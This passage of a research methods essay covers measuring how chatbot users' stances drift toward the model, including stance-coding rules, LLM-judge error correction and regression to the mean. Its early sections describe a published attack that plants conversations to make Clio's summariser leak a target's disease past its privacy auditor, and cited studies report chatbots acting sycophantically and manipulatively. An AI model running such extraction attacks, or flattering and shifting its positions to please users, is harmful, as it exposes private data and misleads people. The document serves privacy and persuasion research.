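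Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about a target and plants conversations designed to join the same cluster as the target's and make the summarising model reveal what the target said. Each test mixed one of 100 synthetic medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

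The attack exposed up to 65 percent of the targets with almost perfect precision when Clio ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese models that Anthropic didn't design it for. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker was confident about 17 of the 100 targets and right about all 17, whereas guessing from the known facts would have been right for about four of them. Larger samples gave better protection. Among 100,000 conversations, the attack on the Claude version exposed two of the 100 targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

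Across all the models tested, the auditor flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had confidently extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. The explanation it gave was that age, gender and common symptoms are generic, which is true of each one separately but not of the combination.

Urania resisted the attack better than Clio. With Claude models and ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right 48 percent of the time against Urania and 100 percent against Clio. The formula at that setting allows one record to make a result 72 billion times as likely, so the formal guarantee is close to worthless. The protection came from how the noise happened to affect the results in this test. Annamalai and colleagues also say that such a large epsilon would probably be inadequate in practice. One of them, Peter Kairouz, co-wrote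 both *URANIA* and *SHIP*, so the team had an interest in the comparison.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether anyone could carry out the attack in practice. In its August 2026 appendix, the company said it publishes a sample's dates only after the study. An outsider would therefore have to plant conversations without knowing the sample dates or the research question. Enough of those conversations would then have to be randomly sampled and pass both automated and human review. Anthropic also gave the pilot's results to a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

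Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover their attack. An outside researcher, or a friend of one, would know a study's design in advance and could arrange for someone to plant conversations. In its appendix, Anthropic considers people who plant conversations and researchers with bad intentions, but as separate threats. Even so, the attack only works if the target's conversation is in the sample, and planting more conversations doesn't make that more likely. For single studies that each draw a new random sample, Anthropic seems right that the risk is small.

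A study of drift across sessions would lose some of that protection because it would have to follow the same people for months. An attacker who knew that a target was in the study could try repeatedly to expose that person.

### Analysis on the user's own device

Another option is to analyse conversations on the user's computer instead of collecting them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) describes a browser tool that checks a chatbot's replies for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery and favouring particular brands. The tool is separate from the chatbot and uses a model with publicly available weights, so that a later version could run entirely on the user's computer. In an experiment with 150 people, immediate warnings reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that participants followed from 71.7 to 53.7 percent.

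A similar tool for drift would also have to record the user's positions. It could then show the tenant a reminder in June, "You supported a rent cap in March," without any company or researcher seeing either conversation. But it would leave a file of the tenant's political opinions on a device that a partner, an employer or the police might open. The reminder could also change what the tenant says next, so researchers couldn't use people who receive reminders to measure ordinary drift.

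Researchers would learn nothing unless the devices sent something back. Each device could add noise to its owner's drift score before sending it, so that nobody else held the true score. But each score would need noise with a scale of 2 at ε = 1, because it is sent individually and not as part of an average. Averaging the scores of 10,000 people would leave about as much noise as a trusted analyst would have to add to the average for 100 people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a study that needs 10,000 people to match the precision of 100, but a university probably could not.

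Trusted execution environments, a compromise between the two arrangements, are sealed-off areas of a computer designed to stop even the operator from reading the data inside. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier Google system that uses a model to summarise records inside such an environment and releases only noisy totals. Users would have to trust the hardware and the published code, but not every employee with access to the logs.

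### How a drift monitor could be misused

A record of how far each person moves toward a chatbot's positions also shows who is easiest to influence. A political campaign could use it to choose whom to target, and a shop could use it to decide who sees a chatbot that promotes sponsored products. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about inferring party allegiance, which campaigns could use to tailor messages to individual voters. A company could also use the drift score to train its chatbot to influence people more.

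Cruder predictors of who is easily influenced already exist. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow manipulative recommendations and reported less awareness of them. The correlation between trust and following the recommendations was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation between people, so trust alone would be a poor way to choose whom to target. A record of when people changed their minds might predict better, unless people who are easily persuaded about rent control are stubborn about everything else.

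Differential privacy doesn't address this objection. It limits what outsiders can learn from published results, but the company still has the raw conversations and can compute any score it likes. Anthropic says in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that its research on usage patterns never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. But Tamkin and colleagues explain that when Anthropic uses Clio to find people who break its rules, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. There are good reasons to do this to catch spammers, but it means that company policy, not the software's design, stops the same system from listing persuadable users.

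A company with the logs can already do all of this, so a public-interest study would give it little new access to data. However, a tested drift measure would save the company the work of developing one, and hackers could steal stored scores or courts could demand them. Companies could reduce these dangers by reporting drift for each topic and model version and deleting individual scores as soon as they have computed the totals. That would work for drift within a session, but measuring drift across sessions requires keeping a record of what each person said until there are later statements to compare it with, which could take months.

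## Reading a user's position from what they type

To measure a change in a user's position, researchers must first assign a value to each statement of it, which social scientists call coding. The coder chooses a claim, finds the user's messages relevant to it, and decides what position each one expresses.

A scale from −2 to +2 suits most claims, as long as it comes with a separate label for messages that express no stance. For the claim "the council should cap rent increases at 3 percent a year", the scale might look like this:

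| Value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Firm support | "The council has to cap increases at 3 percent" |
| +1 | Hedged or implied support | "A 3 percent cap would probably help" |
| 0 | Mixed or undecided | "I honestly can't decide whether a cap is a good idea" |
| −1 | Hedged or implied opposition | "Maybe a cap isn't the way to go" |
| −2 | Firm opposition | "The council should leave rents alone" |
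| No stance expressed | Nothing about the user's own view | "Which cities have rent caps?" |

A user whose stance on rent caps goes from +1 to 0 has become undecided, but one who goes from +1 to "no stance expressed" may only have asked for a shorter letter. If a coder labels both "neutral", supporters who change the subject will seem to have become undecided.

In the first message, the invented tenant complains about rents and asks for a letter, but doesn't say outright that they want a cap. People who complain about rents and then write to their own council usually want what the letter asks for, so +1 seems reasonable. "But people are being pushed out now" also gets +1, though only because it answers an argument against the cap. "Maybe a cap isn't the way to go" gets −1. The tenant has moved two points in the chatbot's direction.

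A stricter coder, who accepts only explicit statements, would mark the first two messages "no stance expressed". That leaves a single reading of −1 and nothing to compare it with. Both coders followed defensible rules, but only the looser one found drift. Researchers should therefore fix their rules before they see any results, and ideally report the results under both a looser and a stricter version.

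### Text that misleads a coder

People often mention a claim to a chatbot without asserting it. A tenant who asks "Don't rent caps just reduce supply?" could be objecting to caps or checking something a landlord said. "Suppose the cap passes. Would my landlord sell?" takes no position on the cap. Requests for drafts are harder to interpret, because a debating student and a committed campaigner can ask for the same speech in the same words. For these, a coder can look for signs that the user holds the view, such as "my letter" or "I want them to understand".

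In role-play, a user may argue the landlord's side to practise for a meeting. Pasted text can also be mistaken for the user's own view, since a tenant who copies in a landlord's email may send the words "rent control never works", often without quotation marks. Sarcasm reverses the literal meaning, so "Great, the market will fix it, just like it has so far" is a criticism of the market even though it is worded as praise.

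Bare agreement, such as "ok", "makes sense" or "fair point", causes the most trouble in a study of drift because it often comes just after the chatbot has made an argument. The user may be agreeing with the argument, agreeing with one fact in it, or expressing approval of the help. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports a related problem with using GPT-5-mini to label chatbot conversations. The model often misclassified users' reactions to replies, such as praise for a detailed plan, so the researchers added a catch-all category for these reactions.

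Written rules can prevent some of these mistakes. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) gives a prompt for labelling whether users express doubt, express confusion or admit an error.

In that prompt, the model may take evidence only from the user's current message, with the chatbot's previous reply as context, and must ignore quoted, hypothetical and third-person statements. A stance judge could use nearly the same rules and also ignore role-play and drafting requests.

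### When the chatbot's words affect the reading of the user's

When a user replies only "fair point" in a conversation about rent caps, a judge needs the chatbot's previous message to work out what the user is agreeing with. But that message is usually longer than the user's and more explicit about the claim, so most of the text about rent caps comes from the chatbot, and the judge may attribute the chatbot's position to the user. Unlike random coding errors, which add noise, this error biases the result by making users who were only being polite appear to have drifted toward the chatbot's position.

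The judge in *Beyond One-Way Influence* was open to this problem, because it saw the chatbot's reply between the two user messages it compared.

In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's reading of one person depends on what others say. They had a language model label a user's stance twice in each of 1,821 Reddit conversations about AI models, once with the user's last message visible and once with it hidden. The two labels matched 77.6 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since the model could still see any earlier messages from the same user.

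They then rewrote the last comment by someone else, still keeping the user's last message hidden. Paraphrasing the comment made almost no difference. Adding arguments in favour of the product raised the average predicted stance by 0.08 on a scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to a net eight in every hundred users moving one step, although the users had typed nothing new. The model's task was to predict a stance, and an argument might reasonably change a prediction. A judge that can read the user's message should be less affected, but a message such as "ok, fair point" adds little information.

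Researchers can check for contamination by coding the same sessions in several ways. The simplest is to hide the chatbot's replies. If the share of sessions with drift toward the model falls from 6 percent to 2, the other 4 points depended on the replies. Those codes may still be correct, because some short answers make sense only in context. Swapping the reply for one that argues the opposite side helps to separate contamination from legitimate use of context. "Maybe a cap isn't the way to go" is clear on its own, so it should get −1 whichever reply comes before it.

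Shuffling tests whether the judge tends to find agreement at the end of a conversation regardless of what the user wrote. The researcher puts the user's messages in random order and has the judge code them again. Any message is now as likely to come first as last, so the average movement should be close to zero. If the judge still reports movement toward the chatbot, the original order of the messages can't explain it.

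More context doesn't reliably make a judge more accurate. In *Not All or None*, Xiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models either a single comment or the whole conversation. On English threads, the whole conversation lowered accuracy for three models and raised it for two. Their method works backward through the thread and drops any earlier comment that makes the model less certain of its answer. It beat both alternatives by about five percentage points on average. In a chatbot log, though, a persuasive reply might make the judge more certain that the user had come to agree, so the method would need the same swap test.

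The choice of annotating model can affect labels more than the amount of context it is given. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which labelled conversations with AI companions, switching the annotating model changed labels three to five times more than extending the context from four turns to 16. A researcher who labelled March's conversations with one model and June's with its successor could find drift in users whose views hadn't changed.

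### How accurately models read stance in conversations

Marreddy, Oota and colleagues (2024) built *USDC*, a dataset for following individual people's positions through long discussions. It covers 764 Reddit threads from 2019, each with 20 to 70 comments, on subjects such as abortion, gun laws and Brexit. In each thread, they tracked the two most active users. GPT-4 and Mistral Large each labelled every comment by those users three times, with a different number of worked examples in the prompt each time, and the team kept the most common of the six labels.

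Three people then labelled 200 of the threads. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people scored 0.57 with each other and 0.49 with the models. The models therefore agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, but this reflects the difficulty of the task as much as the models' ability. "Somewhat against" caused the most disagreement, and the models often chose "strongly against" or "somewhat in favor" instead. The tenant's entire change of position, from +1 to −1, is within this part of the scale.

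Some disagreements came from an unclear target. One commenter wrote, "I am always amazed that the atheist subs are so anti gun." GPT-4 labelled the comment "somewhat against" all three times, while Mistral Large once labelled it "strongly in favor". Both models' explanations described the author as criticising opponents of guns, but their labels referred to different targets, because USDC measures stance toward the post that opened the thread. A fixed claim, such as "the government should restrict gun ownership", would have removed the ambiguity.

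Unlike the scale above, USDC has no midpoint. Its fifth label is "stance not inferrable", so it cannot record that someone has become undecided.

Marreddy and colleagues also had the models judge each comment using only the topic and the comment it answered. GPT-4's labels matched those it gave with the whole thread 68.5 percent of the time, and Mistral Large's matched 52.4 percent of the time. Marreddy and colleagues conclude that the full conversation is important for accurate labels. When measuring drift, however, a judge given the full conversation may attribute the user's later position to earlier messages. It would be safer to cut the context off at the message being coded.

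Newer models do considerably better. An August 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, described progress on stance in multi-turn dialogue as limited. At about that time, the best method on ZS-CSD, a test of Chinese online conversations, scored 43.8 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages F1 across the labels "favor", "against" and "neutral". Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, reported 73.6 for GPT-5.6 and 72.4 for Claude Sonnet 5 on the same test. Both models were tested with reasoning turned off and without examples to learn from, so they can probably do better.

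GPT-5.6 labeled 74.7 percent of the 2,584 test conversations correctly. Nearly all its mistakes involved confusing a stance with "neutral". It swapped "favor" and "against" only 35 times, or in 1.4 percent of conversations. That rate is low, but measuring drift requires labeling the user's stance twice. At the same error rate, about 2.7 percent of sessions in which the user's stance stayed the same would show a complete reversal, roughly half of them toward the chatbot's side. If real drift is also rare, these errors could account for much of the drift a study finds.

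Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6's score fell from 79.7 in two-turn conversations to 68.2 in those with six or more turns. This matters for drift because a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade in long conversations. All five models they prompted without extra training also did worse when the target was a full claim instead of a noun phrase. A drift study still needs a full claim, as the tenant's retreat from one specific cap illustrates.

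### From forum posts to chatbot prompts

These accuracy figures come from people talking to each other, usually to say what they think. About three-quarters of the labelled USDC comments had a stance that the models could infer. In WildChat, by Zu's count, users took an explicit stance in only 8.2 percent of political conversations. GPT-5.6's main weakness, confusing a stance with no stance, would therefore be a much bigger problem in chatbot logs. If a judge searched a million conversations for opinions on rent caps and wrongly accepted one in a thousand, it would return about 1,000 irrelevant conversations, compared with at most 71 usable ones on the earlier estimate.

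Chatbot users also express opinions differently from forum users, who have to argue if they want to influence others. A chatbot user can ask for the argument instead. Aldayel and Alokaili found that implicit hostility in chatbot prompts often took the form of an instruction, such as a request for a story or a joke, while people talking to each other relied more on comparisons and rhetorical framing. Their chatbot sample had only 570 exchanges, but if the pattern holds more widely, excluding every request would discard much of the evidence. Treating every request as the user's own opinion would misclassify students preparing for a debate as campaigners.

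A judge's accuracy on forum posts is thus a poor guide to its accuracy on chatbot logs. Researchers need to hand-label a sample of real prompts, including many requests, pasted text, and the kind of reactions to replies that caused problems in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*.

### Correcting the count

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overstate how often a rare outcome occurs. Suppose 2 percent of sessions contain drift, and a judge catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 10,000 sessions, the judge flags 160 of the 200 that contain drift and 490 of the 9,800 that don't. The total is 650, or 6.5 percent of sessions, which is more than three times the true rate, and only about a quarter of the flags are correct.

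If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can work back to the truth. Let d be the true share of sessions with drift, f the share flagged, s the share of real cases that the judge catches, and a the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags. Then

f = s × d + a × (1 − d)

and solving for d gives

d = (f − a) / (s − a) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. The correction recovers the overall rate but doesn't identify which flags are right. A researcher who reads the flagged sessions to learn how drift happens will still read mostly false alarms.

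When drift is rare, the correction is very sensitive to a, the share of sessions without drift that the judge wrongly flags. If the true drift rate is 2 percent and the researcher believes a is 5 percent, the estimate is 3.3 percent when a is really 6 percent, 0.7 percent when it is 4, and negative when it is 3. A weak judge makes these errors larger, because the formula divides by s − a, which is then small. When s equals a, the judge flags sessions with and without drift equally often, and the formula is undefined.

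Comparisons between chatbots or time periods can be wrong even when the judge is good. Suppose users of two chatbots drift equally often, in 2 percent of sessions, but the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the first chatbot's sessions and 7 percent of the second's, which have longer replies. Applying the first chatbot's correction to both would give drift estimates of 2 percent for the first and 4.6 percent for the second.

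*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real example of this failure in judges that marked exam answers. On biology questions, one judge's s − a was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using a single set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

Researchers could still measure a judge's error rates on WildChat and use them to correct its results on private logs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction works even if drift is much more common in the hand-labelled data than in the logs, provided that the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. However, the Anthropic pilot's trouble with questions tested on WildChat suggests that the error rates might not match.

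### Combining hand labels with machine labels

If people are allowed to read a random sample of the sessions under study, researchers can use prediction-powered inference. They start with the rate of drift that people found in the sample and adjust it according to whether the judge flagged more or fewer sessions there than in the full set:

estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (share flagged in all sessions − share flagged in the sample)

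The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the judge's flags affect the estimate. It is 1 in the original method. A refinement called PPI++ uses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which is about 0.24 for the judge in the example. Only about a quarter of this judge's flags are right, so ten extra flags in the sample probably mean two or three extra cases of real drift. Suppose people find drift in 2.3 percent of the sample, and the judge flags 7.5 percent of the sample but 6.5 percent of all sessions. The sample probably has slightly more drift than the sessions as a whole, so PPI++ lowers the estimate to about 2.1 percent. A weight of 1 would lower it to 1.3 percent.

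The table compares the options for a researcher who can collect up to 2,000 hand labels and has machine labels for a very large number of sessions. It assumes the same judge, a true rate of 2 percent, and correct hand labels.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard correction, using the hand labels to estimate the judge's error rates | ±1.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 | ±0.99 |
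| Hand labels alone | ±0.61 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.24 | ±0.56 |
| Hand-labelling 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged sessions, then reweighting | ±0.42 |

For an outcome this rare, using hand labels alone gives a more precise estimate than correcting the judge with the standard formula. This agrees with the analysis by Lee and colleagues, in which a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over hand labels when the true rate is near 50 percent. PPI++ is only slightly better than hand labels alone, but it is safe because λ shrinks toward zero as the judge gets worse. Fiedler found in simulations that PPI++'s margins of error stayed reliable even with poor judges, but comparing two chatbots with this method requires hand labels for both.

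The judge is most useful for choosing which sessions people should read. In the last row of the table, half of the hand labels go to flagged sessions, which make up 6.5 percent of the total. The researcher then weights each group by its true share, so oversampling flagged sessions doesn't bias the estimate. Reading 1,000 flagged sessions would also turn up about 250 with real drift, compared with about 40 in a random sample of 2,000. Design-based supervised learning uses known sampling probabilities in a similar way when the labels feed into a larger statistical analysis.

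All these methods treat the hand labels as correct, so if the coders count "fair point" as a change of position, every estimate will include it too.

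## Measuring movement toward the model

Once a coder has placed a user's statements on the scale from −2 to +2, the simplest measure of drift is the last value minus the first. The tenant went from +1 to −1 on rent caps, a change of −2. That number shows that support for the cap fell. To show movement toward the chatbot, it needs a sign that depends on the chatbot's position:

drift score = d × (last stance − first stance)

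Here d is +1 if the chatbot's position was higher on the scale than the user's first stance, and −1 if it was lower. The chatbot opposed the cap, so d is −1 and the tenant's drift score is −1 × −2 = +2. A supporter who heard the same arguments and went from +1 to +2 would score −1.

The user's first stance has to come from before the chatbot takes a side, and the last one from after. If the chatbot never took a side, or started with exactly the same stance as the user, movement toward it is undefined. Such a session should get no score rather than a zero, because a zero would mean that the user had a chance to move and didn't.

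The score also leaves out everything between the two readings. A user who goes from +1 to −1 and back to +1 scores zero, the same as one whose stance never changed, so the largest change along the way is also worth reporting.

### Why a shrinking gap is a poor measure

Some studies look at the distance between the user and the chatbot. Suppose a user stays at −1 while the chatbot slides from +1 to −1. The gap closes completely, but the user hasn't moved. Splitting the change avoids this mistake:

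gap closed = user's movement toward the chatbot + chatbot's movement toward the user

If the user goes from −2 to −1 and the chatbot from +2 to 0, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1. The user accounts for one of the three points and the chatbot for two. Their movements add up to the change in the gap only if they don't pass each other. If they swap sides, both have moved a long way, but the gap may be as wide as before.

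The split matters a great deal in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. The researchers recruited 266 people and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers. One group read a fixed statement opposing their own view and could search the web. A second group debated GPT-4o, instructed to oppose their view. A third debated a version that also had personal details, such as the participant's age, occupation and written opinion. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers had the model rate its own position after the debate. The table gives average changes on a five-point scale.

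| Group | Change in people | Change in the model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | none | – | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

People who debated a chatbot changed their stance only slightly more than people who read a statement, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With the standard chatbot, the gap between participant and model closed without the two swapping sides in 69 of 84 debates. The model moved more in 44 of those debates, the participant moved more in 22, and they moved equally in three. The pattern was similar with the personalised chatbot.

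The paper concludes that human opinions barely shifted, but this is hard to judge because its measure ignores the direction of each change. A person who moved one point toward the model counts the same as one who moved a point away. The gap figures allow a rough check. With the standard chatbot, the gap between participants and the model closed by 1.75 points while the model moved by only 1.19, so participants must have moved toward it by at least 0.56 points on average. That is about a third of the reduction in the gap, although some of it may be noise of a kind explained below.

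Opinion changes recorded without a direction are also hard to interpret in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), which coded them from the logs of 83 participants. Of the participants whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent for a balanced chatbot and 33 percent for one that always agreed. Those who changed their opinion with the agreeing chatbot can't have been giving in to opposing arguments, so some of the 59 percent may not have been either.

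Chatbots can change position substantially within a few turns. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to play users who pressed 13 models on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. For 289 of the conversations, an LLM judge labelled the model's position after each of five turns. Only 31.5 percent kept the same label throughout. When the simulated user took a side and asked for the model's opinion, the share of models on the user's side rose from 22 percent after the first turn to 71 percent after the fifth. When the user argued without asking, the share rose from 41 to 78 percent.

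Some of this instability is noise, since two runs with identical settings ended with the same label only 79 percent of the time, but noise wouldn't push the labels so consistently toward the user. The simulated users were told to increase the pressure every turn, which most real users presumably don't do. Two of the models, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly resisted. *Model vs. User* (2026) found a similar shift in the values a model expresses, which started out strong and grew milder, in the direction the user was pushing.

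Comparing the user's last stance with the chatbot's last position would show a lot of agreement that did not come from the user changing stance. The drift score avoids this by using the chatbot's earlier position.

### Borrowed words and conceded points

Measuring whether the user's messages come to resemble the chatbot's is a poor substitute for stance coding, though it may seem easier. It would mostly pick up accommodation, the habit of adopting a conversation partner's wording and style. If the tenant writes, "I don't care about housing supply, I care about being evicted," they have borrowed the chatbot's term to reject its argument.

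*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much ChatGPT and users match each other's word use in WildChat. For each type of word, the score is the chance that a reply contains it when the previous message did, minus the chance that a reply contains it in general. For function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations, ChatGPT averaged 0.068 in English, meaning it was 6.8 percentage points more likely than usual to use a type of function word if the user had just used it. Users averaged 0.035. The difference was larger for common nouns, at 0.442 for ChatGPT and 0.141 for users.

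Users' scores were close to those in two collections of conversations between people. People seem to accommodate ChatGPT about as much as they accommodate each other, so a user's adoption of some of the chatbot's vocabulary is weak evidence of any special influence.

Studies of WildChat disagree on whether accommodation grows during a conversation. Blevins found no consistent trend. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) found that the model adapted at once, while users gradually moved closer to the model's style, but only in their use of pronouns. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) combined shared vocabulary, function words, politeness and emotional tone into one score, which fell over the conversation. The different measures probably explain much of the disagreement, but accommodation is a poor substitute for stance because it can rise, fall or stay flat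 depending on how researchers define it.

A chatbot can also accommodate its user without changing the user's mind. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism. An LLM judge found sycophancy in 87 to 98 percent of the conversations, depending on the model's instructions. Participants rated the sycophantic conversations as more persuasive, but sycophancy wasn't associated with how much their opinions changed. This last finding is tentative because so few conversations were free of sycophancy.

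A debater can concede an argument but change its stance on the claim less than the concession suggests, as the tenant may have done with "fair point". *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), a study of debates between models, measured the two separately. It recorded whether each side accepted, rejected or ignored the other's arguments, and also asked each side to rate the original claim.

### Regression to the mean

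A drift score can be positive even when nobody has changed their mind. Every coded stance contains some error, because people sometimes overstate their views and coders sometimes misread them. Many users whose first reading is −2 happened to have a negative error. Their next reading has a new error, which will probably be less extreme. Milder readings therefore tend to follow very high or low ones, a pattern called regression to the mean.

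The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the readings, r, which is the share of the variation between them that reflects real differences between people. If μ is the average stance in the population, then for people who haven't changed,

expected next reading = μ + r × (first reading − μ)

Suppose r is 0.6 and μ is 0. Users whose first reading is −2 will average 0.6 × −2 = −1.2 the next time. If the chatbot took a centrist position, their average drift score is +0.8, which looks like persuasion. *Regressive research* gives the coin toss as an example of a completely unreliable measure. With such a measure, r is 0 and the next readings average 0 wherever the users started.

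The chatbot's behaviour determines whether these errors cancel out. If it argues for the same strong position with everyone, users who start far from that position will seem to approach it and users who start close to it will seem to retreat. These errors roughly cancel if the analysis includes both groups. With a centrist chatbot, the errors add up because everyone's second reading tends to be nearer the middle. If first readings have a standard deviation of one point, the average false drift is about 0.3 points. If a sycophantic chatbot takes a stronger version of each user's view, regression looks like movement away from the chatbot.

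The errors also add up when a chatbot opposes every user, as the one in *Beyond One-Way Influence* did. Participants started almost 3.5 points from the model on a four-point-wide scale, so most had little room to move further away. Regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the 0.56-point movement toward the model.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that regression to the mean can look convincingly like social influence. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, they told the student that the average rating from a group of other students was on the screen but hidden. A computer had made up the group ratings. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again, and their answers had moved toward the group ratings they had never seen.

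The computer set each group rating above, below or equal to the student's own. A face the student first rated near 8 had little room for a higher group rating, so it usually got a lower one, and the student's second rating also tended to fall by chance. When Yu and Chen adjusted for the first rating, the apparent conformity disappeared.

Survey answers can be reliable enough that regression to the mean matters little. In the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, the before and after answers of people who didn't talk to the model correlated at 0.94. At that reliability, people who first answered −2 would average −1.88 the second time. Stances coded from chat messages are probably much less reliable, given that human coders of Reddit threads agreed only moderately.

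### Separating drift from noise

One remedy is to take several readings before the chatbot takes a side. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly suggests assessing patients repeatedly before treatment. If one reading has a reliability of 0.6, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.82. Users whose early readings average −2 would then have an expected next reading of −1.64, so the false drift falls from 0.8 points to 0.36.

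An even better method uses one early reading to select users with extreme views and another as the starting point. Users selected because their first reading was −2 would average −1.2 on the second, before the chatbot had argued anything. If their views didn't change, they would average −1.2 afterwards too, so the false drift would disappear. This assumes that the errors in the readings are independent, which they won't be if a judge misses the same user's sarcasm every time. It also requires users to state their position at least twice before the chatbot responds to it, and the tenant did so only once.

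Researchers can also shuffle the pairs to get a baseline. Chen, Guan and Jeong compared each user's wording with that of the chatbot in the same conversation and that of a chatbot in a randomly chosen one. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) used a similar baseline for dialogue between people. In film scripts, replies matched the previous line more closely than random lines did on only one of nine types of function word.

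For stance, the researcher would keep each user's readings but swap in the position that the chatbot took in someone else's conversation about rent caps. The researcher should swap only between users with the same first stance, so that regression to the mean affects the real and shuffled pairs equally. Suppose users whose first reading is −2 later average −1.0 if their chatbot argued for the cap and −1.4 if it argued against. Regression alone would bring both groups to −1.2, so it can't explain the 0.4-point difference between them. The chatbot's argument is an obvious possible cause.

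But shuffling fails if the chatbot tells everyone the same thing. The shuffled pairs are then identical to the real ones, so the test will show no effect even if the chatbot has persuaded thousands of people.

Topics that the chatbot never addressed can provide a baseline for how much users' scores change anyway. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends using periods without an intervention for the same purpose. Suppose users give their views on rent caps and cycle lanes in March and again in June, and the chatbot argued only about rent caps. If users whose first reading was −2 move up by 0.8 points on cycle lanes and 1.0 on rent caps, only 0.2 points of the movement on rent caps are left to explain. This comparison requires that the two topics be equally easy to code and that users hold their views on them equally firmly. Users who twice give an unprompted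 opinion on a topic the chatbot never addressed may do so because they feel strongly about it, which would make the baseline too stable and the remaining drift too large.

If none of these comparisons is possible, a researcher can subtract the regression that the formula predicts. This requires knowing the average stance of chatbot users on rent caps, which nobody does. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, suggest trying a range of plausible averages. With a reliability of 0.6, users whose first reading is −2 would have an expected second reading of −1.6 if the average is −1, and −0.8 if it is +1. The false drift could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2 points, so an average drift of one point in a study could be entirely noise.

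### Changes of confidence

People can become more or less sure of a view without changing sides. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI response. The slider had no midpoint, so participants had to pick a side. The researchers sorted the changes into five categories, shown here with examples for a chatbot that opposes a rent cap.

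| Category | What the user does | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Switches to the AI's side | +1 to −1 | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | Already agrees and becomes surer | −1 to −2 | 28.7% |
| Weakening | Still disagrees but is less sure | +2 to +1 | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | Gives the same rating | +1 to +1 | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moves away from the AI's side | +1 to +2 | 19.3% |

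In all, 58.7 percent of responses moved toward the AI's side, and a study that counted only flips from one side to the other would miss nearly two-thirds of those shifts. The choice of measure could also change which chatbot looks more persuasive. Wu and colleagues found that a highly confident tone tended to shift how strongly people held their beliefs but was less effective at getting them to switch sides.

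Some of the deviation came from participants misunderstanding which side the AI had taken. When Wu and colleagues instead used the side participants thought it had taken, deviation fell from 19.3 to 12.2 percent. A coder working from a log would know what the chatbot wrote but often wouldn't know how the user understood it.

A study of logs needs a separate category for reinforcement, because the drift score has no direction when a user starts with exactly the same stance as the chatbot. Reinforcement is the main concern in conversations where a chatbot and a user build up a delusion together, since the user may never change sides.

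Small changes in confidence are hard to see in chat messages. A change of one percentage point on the slider counted, but most changes that small would not show up on a five-point scale. Users who start at −2 are already at the end of that scale, so it can't record any reinforcement of their view. Accommodation can also look like weakening, because a user who starts writing "probably" may only have picked up the word from the chatbot.

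### Drift across linked histories

With a linked history, a researcher can separate changes during sessions from changes between them. For example, the tenant might end the March session at −1, express a stance of 0 on rent caps at the start of a June session, and return to −1 after the chatbot repeats its argument.

| Period | Change in stance | Drift score |
|---|---|---|
| March session | +1 to −1 | +2 |
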